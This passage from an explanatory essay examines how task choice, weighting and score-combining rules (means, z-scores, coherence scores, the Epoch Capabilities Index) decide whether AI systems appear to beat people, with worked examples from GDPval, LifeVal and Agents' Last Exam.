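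Testers can also give people time to prepare. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. The experts knew only roughly what problem they would face. They all had directly relevant research experience, so the study time mostly refreshed and updated their knowledge. Someone new to the field would have gained much less from the same preparation. METR relied on existing experience instead. The people it timed for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had worked in relevant fields for about five years on average.

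Practice would ruin some tests. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates the fewest actions anyone needs to finish a game once they know its rules, and compares this with the fewest actions that people needed on a first attempt. The difference is the number of extra actions needed to explore and learn. If people could practise the same game first, most of those extra actions would disappear, and the test would no longer measure how well they learn. Practising on a different game would avoid this problem and still let people get used to the controls. It would also partly offset the advantage of a model whose developers had trained it on similar puzzles.

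The case for allowing study time is stronger for tests of knowledge. The accountant in the first example needed only 11 more correct geometry answers to overtake the AI system with equal weights, and a few days with a school textbook might have been enough. But if testers count those days against her 100 hours, she has less time for the tax questions.

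## Choosing the tasks and their weights

Even when an AI system and a person have the same time, tools and preparation, the result depends on which tasks they are given and how those tasks are weighted. Suppose the AI system scores 90 on one kind of task and 30 on another, while the person scores 60 on both. If the first kind carries a share w of the total weight, the AI system averages 90w + 30(1 − w), or 30 + 60w. The person averages 60 for any w, so the AI system wins exactly when w is more than one half.

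Whether an AI system outperforms a person across many tasks depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted. The AI system wins when Σᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ − hᵢ) is positive, where aᵢ and hᵢ are the AI system's and the person's scores on tasks of kind i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that kind. If each side leads on at least one kind, the choice of weights can make either one the winner.

A test has weights even if nobody chose them. If a test has 120 tasks of the first kind and 80 of the second, and every task counts the same, w is 0.6 and the AI system wins 66 to 60.

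The choice of tasks can also change which of two AI models ranks higher. In *OccuBench* (2026), a set of simulated professional tasks from ten industries, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of tasks overall and Qwen 3.5 Plus completed 69.9%. But Qwen led by 81% to 67% in commerce, so a shop owner should probably use that result rather than the overall ranking.

### Four ways to draw the tasks

Testers can start from a list of cognitive abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, and give each ability the same weight. This tends to favour people. Psychologists compiled such lists by testing people, so the lists consist of abilities that nearly all adults have to some degree. A list compiled by studying computers might have included multiplying thousand-digit numbers.

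Testers who care about the economy usually draw tasks from paid work. Most people have trained for one occupation, so an AI system that is passable at dozens of them will easily beat any one person. It will do much worse against a different professional in each occupation. These tests usually leave out physical work, which helps the AI system in both comparisons.

The testers have to decide whether to weight the work by hours or by pay. Suppose a firm buys nine hours of clerical work at $20 an hour and one hour of legal work at $200. Legal work is 10% of the hours but 53% of the pay. If the AI system scores 90 on legal work and 30 on clerical work, it averages 36 when weighted by hours and 62 when weighted by pay. A person who scores 60 on both would therefore beat the AI system only if the testers weight by hours.

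A third approach is to choose and weight tasks by how people spend their time. This favours ordinary adults, who have practised most of their daily activities for years. But testers have to remove activities that an AI system can't do for someone, including sleep, which takes up a large share of people's time. The remaining errands and paperwork suit a system with a web browser much better than removed activities such as looking after a toddler.

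Finally, testers can pick tasks by who can or can't solve them, and this can change whether the AI system or the person scores higher. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 expert-written questions, rejected questions that AI models answered correctly. ARC-AGI kept puzzles that people could solve.

Suppose an AI system gets 60% of 1,000 questions right and a person gets 50%, with no relation between which ones they get right. Two ways of filtering the questions would each put the person ahead by at least 40 points. If the testers remove every question the AI system answered correctly, it scores zero on the remaining 400 and the person still scores 50%. If they instead keep only the questions the person answered correctly, she scores 100% and the AI system still scores 60%.

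In practice the effect is smaller and fades with time, because later models fail on different questions. Removing the questions AI can answer also does little to help a single person in the comparison. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam come from specialists in many subjects, so any one person would presumably fail most of them, though the question writers together would do very well.

### GDPval: a new opponent for every field

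GDPval, which OpenAI named after gross domestic product, is the best-known test drawn from paid work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations. The professionals who created the tasks averaged more than 14 years' experience. Each task would take a person hours or days.

The AI system and a professional each produce the same piece of work, such as a report. An expert then compares the two without knowing which is which, a method that *ShellBench* (2026) describes as "blinded expert preferences". If there are no ties, a result of 50% means that experts preferred the AI system's work in half of the comparisons. It doesn't measure how much of the work was correct.

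GDPval compares the AI system with a group of specialists rather than one person: someone from finance on a finance task, and someone from sales on a sales task. These specialists are experienced professionals, but not the best in the world.

Suppose a professional wins half of the comparisons in her own occupation, because her opponent there is about as good as she is, and 5% in each of the other 43 occupations. If all 44 count equally, she wins 6% overall. An AI system that won 30% of its comparisons would be clearly worse than the professionals in their own fields, but would win five times as often as she does across the whole set.

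As mentioned earlier, OpenAI apparently left GDPval out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra, so neither comparison is available for that model.

### Why tests of paid work disagree

In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported that popular AI models scored below 25% in a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 50 industries. The figures match those in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley-led benchmark of 55 subfields. Its best system, which ran GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. But two months earlier, the older GPT-5.2 had completed 79.6% of the professional tasks in *OccuBench*.

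Experts drew many of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam from their own projects, which had taken them days or weeks. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. The AI systems worked on virtual machines with real professional software. Sun and colleagues compare their benchmark with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork.

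| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Industry experts | Upwork projects | Industry experts |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 open) | About 250 | 1,490 (150 public) |
| Subfields covered, out of 55 | 16 | 14 | 55 |
| Time a person needs | Hours to days | Hours to days | Hours to weeks |
| Marking | Human experts | Human experts | Mostly automatic scripts |

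The subfields come from Agents' Last Exam, so its full coverage of them is expected. The Remote Labor Index bases its weights on what clients post on a freelance marketplace, where work that firms keep in-house presumably rarely appears.

Much of the difference between verdicts comes from how the work is marked. The 24.0% counts only tasks with full marks. The same system's average score was 64.7 on the easiest of the benchmark's three tiers, 36.0 on the middle one and 11.2 on the hardest, or about 42 across all tasks. Many tasks also have a condition the work must meet to earn any marks. A program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however well it does everything else. In GDPval, an expert could still prefer the AI's flawed work if the professional's version was worse.

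The mix of easy and hard tasks matters as well.

| Tier | Tasks | Full marks, best overall system |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% |

Sun and colleagues put workflows that current systems could partly complete in the Near-Term tier and the hardest ones in the Last-Exam tier, which is meant to leave room for progress. This is a reasonable way to build a test that will last, but the overall figure then depends partly on how many hard tasks the team included. Without the Last-Exam tasks, the figure would have been about 31%.

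Scores also vary by subject. Averaged over several harnesses, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 55–85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education. A test weighted by the number of teachers would therefore give a much lower score than one weighted by the number of mathematicians.

Showing that AI systems are "far from human level" would require a human score, but the main results of Agents' Last Exam compare AI systems with each other. An expert completed the project behind each externally submitted task, so people can evidently do such work. But those experts had days or weeks, while each AI run was limited to five hours. The limit stopped only 3.8% of runs, so a longer limit would probably not have changed the AI scores much, but a person held to five hours would have failed many of the tasks.

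One person would also struggle with the range of tasks. The Full-Spectrum tier has one task from each subfield, so someone who could do only the task from her own subfield would score 1.8%, compared with 22.7% for the AI system. Most people could do a few others, but the best system probably beat any individual on that tier, even in June 2026.

AI systems have improved since then. Business Standard doesn't specify whether GPT-6 Astra's 59.3% is the share of tasks with full marks or an average score, so it could be an improvement on either 24% or about 42%.

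Broad averages can also hide kinds of work that nobody tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) questions whether making benchmarks harder brings them closer to the structure of human work, and recommends realistic tasks, more detailed scoring, and wider coverage of domains and skills. Of the 55 subfields that Sun and colleagues considered, 13 were missing from all 16 major benchmarks, so an average over those benchmarks gives each missing subfield a weight of zero.

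### OpenAI's everyday tasks

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday tasks outside work, such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

OpenAI started from two surveys of how people spend their time, one American and one multinational. It then asked a representative sample of 3,995 people where they would most want help from a personal assistant. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, about 100 users wrote the tasks and the rubrics for marking them. They had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. For example, someone who proposed a financial planning task was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

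The resulting distribution differs noticeably from how people spend their time. OpenAI dropped sleeping and eating, and the survey favoured chores that people would like to hand over, which may be the ones they do slowly or badly. The final 169 tasks all have the same weight, however much time people spend on each.

In *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developer forum, 박정환 (2026) extracted the scores from OpenAI's charts. Astra's 80.6% is an average reward over several attempts at each task and may include partial credit, so it doesn't mean Astra completed 80.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 80.0% at about half the estimated cost. The individual results HeadTopics quotes are higher than the average: 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after a move, 98% for organizing volunteers before a flood and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes.

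OpenAI doesn't appear to have measured a human baseline for LifeVal. HeadTopics describes how the company made the benchmark and quotes one of its researchers, but mentions no test of people. We therefore don't know whether an ordinary adult would score higher or lower than 80.6%. A person probably wouldn't reach 100% either, since someone applying for a benefit for the first time can easily miss a requirement.

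LifeVal would be an unusually good test to give to people because one adult could plausibly attempt every task, unlike the tasks in GDPval, which span 44 occupations. At an hour per task, the set would take about a month of full-time work. The testers would have to give the person the same background about each family and budget that the AI system gets. They would also need someone who knows the United States, because the tasks include an application for food assistance in Texas and checking answers from the American law school entrance exam.

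### "Human-level" without a distribution

Majumdar (2026) argues formally in *The Relativity of AGI* that whether a system is an AGI depends on the tasks chosen. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning that system A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ over those tasks, a performance measure Π and a resource budget B. The budget limits computing, memory, attempts, time and tool use. He considers the claim undefined, rather than false, unless T, μ, Π and B are all specified.

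Majumdar measures generality as G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], the system's expected performance on a task τ drawn at random from μ. In the two-task example, G = 30 + 60w. Because w depends on μ, G is undefined until someone chooses μ.

He rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition for two reasons. First, people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, rule for combining abilities or budget for measuring them. Second, even if everyone agreed on a representative person, that person wouldn't be general in any formal sense, because people are good at what their surroundings and culture have prepared them for. For example, they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a machine. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison.

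The first reason is a convincing criticism of the phrase on its own, but testers can answer it by naming the person, the tasks, the weights and the budget. "Scored higher than this person" then has a clear meaning. The second reason matters less here because one runner can beat another even if neither is fast, and an AI system can likewise beat a person whose abilities are narrow.

The weights don't matter if an AI system does better than a person on every task in the family within the same budget. The testers still have to fix the family and the budget, and the weights matter if the person does better on even one kind of task. Majumdar's examples of arithmetic and everyday language suggest that an AI system will rarely do better on every task in a broad family.

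Majumdar also reports a proof that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. The cause is "cliff sets", his term for groups of tasks on which the system's performance drops sharply. A pass-or-fail label is vulnerable to this because a system may only just qualify.

Differences between average scores are less sensitive to the choice of tasks and weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes each contestant's average by at most one point, and the gap between them by at most two. Moving less than 5% of the weight therefore cannot erase a ten-point lead. But replacing one of the 169 tasks in LifeVal could reverse Astra's 0.6-point lead over GPT-5.6.

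### When the claimant picks the tasks

The company that makes a model often also chooses the tasks. OpenAI created both GDPval and LifeVal, and it used LifeVal for a year to track its models and decide what to improve. Whoever defines AGI also decides when people can announce that it has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Such a standard can still be sound, but its author isn't independent.

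Selective reporting can make an AI system appear better than a person when the two are equally good. Suppose they are equal on average over 20 kinds of task, and the differences between their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the system's developer publishes only the ten kinds on which the system does best, it will appear to be ahead by about 11.5 points. A sceptic who publishes only the other ten can make it appear behind by the same amount.

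Preregistration would prevent this kind of selection. The testers would publish the tasks, weights and marking rule before anyone ran the test, and then report every result. But a company that already knows what its model is good at can still preregister a favourable list.

Held-out tasks address a different problem, training on the test. Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks, kept 1,017 private and were still checking the other 323. They plan to move private tasks into the public set from time to time and replace the ones they retire. LifeVal's tasks are mostly unpublished too, but OpenAI holds them, so secrecy doesn't stop the company from tuning its own models on them. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* adds that outsiders lack the scoring code and margins of error they would need to check the results.

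Having independent testers choose the tasks removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but these testers have preferences of their own. A benchmark that AI systems solve within a month is of little use to the people who built it, so they have a reason to prefer tasks that AI systems find hard. Independence also doesn't guarantee broad coverage. The ARC Prize Foundation chose the games in ARC-AGI-3. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation warns that such closed puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

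Agents' Last Exam has a similar gap. Sun and colleagues rejected tasks whose results nobody could check objectively, such as designing a game with monsters, and preferred tasks such as reproducing an existing game. This makes the marking fairer but gives open-ended design almost no weight. Leaving out such tasks may well favour AI systems, because METR found them to be worse at tasks that depend on judgement.

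Drawing tasks at random from a list that neither side wrote, such as the US government's classification of occupations, would remove most of the testers' control over which tasks are included. The result would still depend partly on chance. If the gap between the AI system and the person varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, a random sample of 169 tasks gives the average gap a margin of error of about six points.

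Another option is to let each side choose half of the test. In the two-task example, the AI system and the person would each pick the kind of task they are better at and tie at 60. In the four-subject test from the beginning, the AI system would pick geometry and the accountant would pick unfamiliar software. The AI system would win by 67.5 to 60, because its lead in geometry is larger than hers in software. This rule is fair to both sides, but it ignores the two subjects that neither side picks, including the tax advice that clients pay the accountant for.

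Testers who can't agree on weights can still publish the weight at which the winner changes. In the four-subject test, the AI system wins if geometry counts for more than about 22% of the total and tax, contracts and software share the rest equally. A reader who runs a small accounting firm can see that geometry is a much smaller part of the firm's work than that.

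## Combining task scores into one verdict

After the testers have fixed the tasks and their weights, they need a rule for choosing a winner from the contestants' lists of scores. In the four-subject test, the AI system beats the accountant on average, 70% to 67.5%. Suppose a bookkeeper also takes the test and gets 60% in every subject. She has the lowest average, but she wins under some rules because she has no weak subject.

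### From the average to the weakest subject

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, lets a point gained in one subject make up for a point lost in another. The generalised mean has a setting, p, that controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M_p = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the contestant's lowest score.

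| Rule | AI system | Accountant | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 70 | 67.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 63.3 | 58.7 | 60 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| Subjects at 60% or above | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The AI system beats the accountant under all four means. The bookkeeper overtakes the accountant between the geometric and harmonic means, and overtakes the AI system just before p = −2, where the AI system's score falls to 59.8.

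A zero on any task makes a contestant's geometric mean zero, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. It also makes the minimum zero. A contestant who scores 100 on seven tasks and 0 on three has an arithmetic mean of 70, but under either of the other two rules would lose to someone who scored 1 out of 100 on all ten.

Requiring a pass mark on every ability works like taking the minimum score, but the result is only pass or fail. With a pass mark of 60, only the bookkeeper passes. Burnell and colleagues use this kind of rule when they ask whether a system is above the human median on all ten faculties. The rule is sensitive to bad luck. A contestant with an independent 95% chance of passing each test passes all of them 60% of the time when there are ten tests, but only 8% of the time when there are 50. A tester can therefore fail nearly anyone by adding more tests.

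### Counting the tasks each side wins

Another rule is to compare two contestants task by task and count who wins more often, as GDPval does. Scores on different tasks then don't have to share a common unit. In the four-subject test, the AI system wins geometry and contracts and the accountant wins tax and software, so they tie.

Counting wins ignores the margins. A contestant who wins six tasks by one point each and loses four by 50 points each wins six to four, despite averaging 19.4 points less per task. Counting wins can also fail to produce a best contestant.

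| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Person A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Person B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The AI system beats person A on tasks 1 and 3. Person A beats person B on tasks 1 and 2, and person B beats the AI system on tasks 2 and 3. Each contestant therefore beats one opponent and loses to the other, both times by two tasks to one. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox. In a knockout contest among the three, whoever sits out the first round wins.

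Even if the AI system wins more tasks than person A, and person A wins more than person B, the AI system may not win more than person B, so a result against one opponent may not generalise to others. Averages can't rank contestants in a circle because they give each one a single number, and in this example all three average 2.

### Putting scores on a common scale

To average scores, testers need a common scale. One task may have a score in percent, another in seconds and a third in dollars saved. The usual solution is to measure each score against the human distribution:

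z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the contestant's score, μ is people's average score, and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, a measure of how much those scores vary. A z of +1 means the contestant scored one standard deviation above people's average, which is better than 84% of people if scores follow a bell curve.

Dividing by σ gives great weight to tasks on which people hardly differ. Suppose people average 99% on simple addition, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 50% on geometry, with a standard deviation of 20. One point in addition then counts as much as 20 points in geometry. An AI system that gets 96% on addition and 90% on geometry has a raw average of 93%, compared with 74.5% for people. But its z-scores are −3 and +2, which average −0.5, so it ranks below the average person.

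This result can be reasonable, since a client might be right to worry about a bookkeeping system that makes four times as many addition mistakes as people do. But people may also differ little on a task because it is so easy that the remaining errors are typing slips, and then the rule gives the most weight to the least informative task. If everyone in the sample gets full marks, σ is zero and the formula doesn't work.

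Percentiles avoid very large negative or positive values. The AI system's addition score would put it near the bottom of the human range, but its percentile could not fall below 0. Percentiles also limit the credit for strengths, because a system that slightly outperforms the best person in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is a thousand times better.

Averaging ratios of measures such as speed can make each side look better than the other. Suppose the AI system processes 20 invoices an hour to a clerk's 10, and answers 5 letters an hour to her 10. Dividing its speed by hers gives 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the system seems 25% faster. Dividing her speed by its speed also gives an average of 1.25, so she seems 25% faster too. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions, so it is the better choice here, even if the tester doesn't want to penalise weaknesses.

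### Ten abilities and one average

With scores in standard units, one can calculate how many people an AI system beats on the average of ten abilities from how many it beats on each. The calculation assumes that the abilities count equally, that their scores follow bell curves, alone and in combination, and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation r. At r = 0 the abilities are unrelated, and at r = 1 people rank in the same order on all of them.

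Each ability has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The variance of a person's total is then 10, plus r for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different abilities. Dividing the total by 10 to get the average divides the variance by 100:

Variance of the average = (10 + 90r)/100 = (1 + 9r)/10

If the correlation r between abilities is 0.5, people's average scores have a variance of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.74. An AI system that is one standard deviation above the mean on every ability has an average score of +1. That is 1/0.74, or 1.35, standard deviations above the mean of people's average scores, which is better than 91% of people.

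The last column below shows a jagged system that scores +3 on seven abilities and −2 on the other three. Its average is (21 − 6)/10, or +1.5.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of people's averages | People beaten on average by a system at +1 on everything | People beaten on average by the jagged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 99.9% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 91% | 98% |
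| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 93% |

The even system beats 84% of people on each ability, whatever r is. It beats more of them on the ten-ability average because people are uneven. Someone who outperforms it at reasoning will often do worse on something else, so few people average as high across all ten abilities as they score on their best ones. At r = 0.5, though, the system beats only about 46% of people on every one of the ten abilities.

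At r = 0.5, the jagged system has a higher average score than about 98% of people, but about 98% of people beat it on each of its three weak abilities. Only about one person in 700 loses to it on all ten abilities. If the three weak abilities were memory, attention and judging other people's intentions, nearly everyone could show that the system was worse than they were at something basic, and its developer could truthfully reply that it had beaten nearly everyone overall.

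The system's 98% depends heavily on the scale. If the testers average percentiles instead of z-scores, the seven strengths count for at most 100 each, and the system averages 71 and beats about four people in five. The result also depends on how bad the weaknesses are. On a task where people average 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of zero gives a z-score of −9, not −2. With three abilities at −9, the system would average −0.6 and beat only about 21% of people.

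The size of r is an assumption here, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Studies have repeatedly found positive correlations between people's broad abilities, as Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Textbooks commonly estimate that a general factor accounts for 40–50% of the differences between people on a varied set of mental tests, which would put r at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Correlations vary from pair to pair, but the variance formula still holds if r is their average.

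These figures are for basic mental abilities. Skills that need years of training, such as tax advice and contract drafting, may well be less closely related to each other. If so, the same z-scores would rank an AI system higher among people on a broad set of professional tasks than on basic abilities, because a lower r makes it easier to beat people on average score across tasks.

### A score that penalises weak spots

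Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets an AI system look general while it fails completely at something essential. The proposed alternative is a "coherence" score based on the generalised mean. Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. The method is to calculate M_p for every p between −1 and 1 and take the average, which is the area under the curve divided by its width:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

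Fourati applied this to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, using an early version in which GPT-5's total was 58%, since revised to 57%.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

By this measure GPT-5 is much further from 100 than its average suggests, although its lead over GPT-4 is larger in relative terms. Much of the gap between this measure and the average comes from GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories. That zero should make its geometric mean 0, but it comes out at 16 because the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth to avoid breaking down. A memory score of just one point out of 100 would raise the geometric mean to about 39 and the coherence score by half, to about 36.

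Even a system with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have a coherence score just under 40. Fourati also modelled a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scored 30 for memory storage and was otherwise unchanged. This would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

The stricter means also depend on how finely the testers divide an ability. GPT-5's score of 70 for on-the-spot reasoning is an average over five parts, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. The weighted geometric mean of those parts is 19. Visual processing similarly drops from 40 to about 1. Fourati takes this as a sign that the original ability scores are inflated. It also shows a problem with the method, because a finer division is more likely to produce a zero, and a tester can lower almost any contestant's score by splitting the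 abilities further.

Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2 as outside support for GPT-5's coherence score of 24. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on that benchmark, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a mean of ability scores are different quantities. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not show that its abilities are 95% coherent.

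The measure is least convincing when some tests are much harder than others. Fourati also applied it to 17 published benchmarks, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averages 58%. Its harmonic mean is only 11%, mostly because it scored 1.0% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Nearly all adults would score zero there, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 lacks a basic competence. A low score should count as a serious weakness only on tests where ordinary people do well, and a mean of raw percentages can't account for how people score.

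### When strengths should make up for weaknesses

A strength can make up for a weakness only when the work doesn't need both abilities at once. Suppose a system scores 100 on seven abilities and 0 on three. If it is given ten separate jobs that each need a different one of these abilities, it completes seven, so the arithmetic mean of 70 describes its performance well. But it can't complete a single project that needs all ten abilities, so a score of 0 is more accurate for that kind of work.

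Hendrycks and colleagues support the project. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories can process a whole set of files each time it answers. This takes a lot of compute, and they argue that it fails on work that builds up context over days or weeks. Web search can similarly cover for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

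The geometric mean and the minimum can penalize a single missing ability too heavily. A blind person who scored zero for visual processing and 100 on the other nine abilities would get 0 on both measures, although she clearly has general intelligence. She uses hearing, touch, software and other people to do things that others do by sight. If an AI system's workaround does the job just as well, it seems odd to mark the system down for using it.

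For a contest between an AI system and a person over separate tasks, the arithmetic mean seems the better default. The examiner marks finished work, so a bad memory already lowers the score on every task that needs a good one, and a stricter mean would penalise it again. For a claim that a system has general intelligence, it makes more sense to require a minimum level in each ability, since a high average could come entirely from a few of them.

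Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside the coherence score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a more basic request, that Hendrycks and colleagues disclose the weights and the rule for combining scores in their test, because both are their own choices.

### One scale for contestants who took different tests

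All these rules assume that everyone attempted the same tasks. In practice, researchers test each AI model on a different selection of benchmarks, so a plain average would favour a model tested on easy ones. Exam boards have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

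The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI models. It builds on work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but enough models had taken the same benchmarks to link them all. The formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

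Expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

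| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a model's capability from a single benchmark score s, as D_b + ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI suggests an ECI of about 150, while the same score on WeirdML suggests about 157. Two models can therefore be ranked even if they have no benchmark in common, though a ranking based on one score each would be very rough. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to estimate capability from scores near either end.

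A single number summarises AI models fairly well because models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension explained about half the variation in benchmark scores. A much weaker second dimension distinguished models that were good at computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from others. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague recognised this profile as typical of the Claude models.

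The analysis gives two possible explanations for the main dimension. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The second dimension is slight evidence for the latter. If that explanation is right, there is no reason to expect people's scores to rise together as AI scores do, because people have to choose what to learn.

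The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model could have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall if it did better on mathematics benchmarks than on others. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing the questions. Equal distances on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals.

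### Average people ranked above experts

The ECI ranks AI models only against each other. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to a similar scale, average people ranked above domain experts because the two groups had taken different tests.

Suppose AI models find a puzzle test and a science test equally hard, so both have a difficulty of 150 on the ECI scale, and both have a slope of 0.1. Ordinary people score 95% on the puzzles and experts score 80% on the science. The ECI formula then puts ordinary people at 179 and experts at 164.

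If ordinary people had also taken the science test and scored 30%, that would have put them at 142. If the experts had taken the puzzle test and scored 95%, that would have put them at 179. Averaging the two estimates for each group gives about 160 for ordinary people and 172 for experts, so adding the missing scores reverses the ranking.

Missing data would do less damage if people and AI models found the same tests hard. AI models can share one difficulty scale because they tend to struggle with the same things. But that scale is based on how badly the models do, so ordinary people get a lot of credit for common-sense questions they find easy.

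The Policy Lab first tried to solve this by removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. This put the human groups in a sensible order on the original scale, which uses smaller numbers than the ECI: 0.55 for average people, 1.54 for skilled generalists, 2.54 for domain experts and 4.53 for top performers. But it also removed many of the tasks where people most clearly outperformed AI, so the result applies only to technical and scientific tests.

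It then put all the benchmarks back and filled in estimates for some of the missing human scores. Most of the expert groups moved above average people again, but average people still ranked too high. The Policy Lab thinks this was because average people still had no scores on the hard benchmarks.

In August 2026 the Policy Lab tried a larger change, described in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Each AI model and each group of people gets four ability scores instead of one, and each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities. The Policy Lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long computer tasks) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The new version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that weren't used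 to fit it.

Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, which was too few to rank the human groups. The Policy Lab therefore assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that committees are at least as good as their members. These assumptions are reasonable for puzzles and science, but they fix the order of the groups in advance and rule out the possibility that years of specialising leave experts worse than generalists at something else.

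With so few scores, the labels on the groups also matter. Two scores stayed the same between the first and second versions, but their labels changed. The estimated 89.8% on the MMLU exam was relabelled from "domain experts" to "high school top performers", and the score of a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad was relabelled from "top performer" to "domain expert".

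The four-ability version still lets strengths make up for weaknesses within each benchmark, because it adds up the weighted abilities. The Policy Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge. It therefore chose the additive version for a practical reason, and the choice doesn't show that strengths actually make up for weaknesses.

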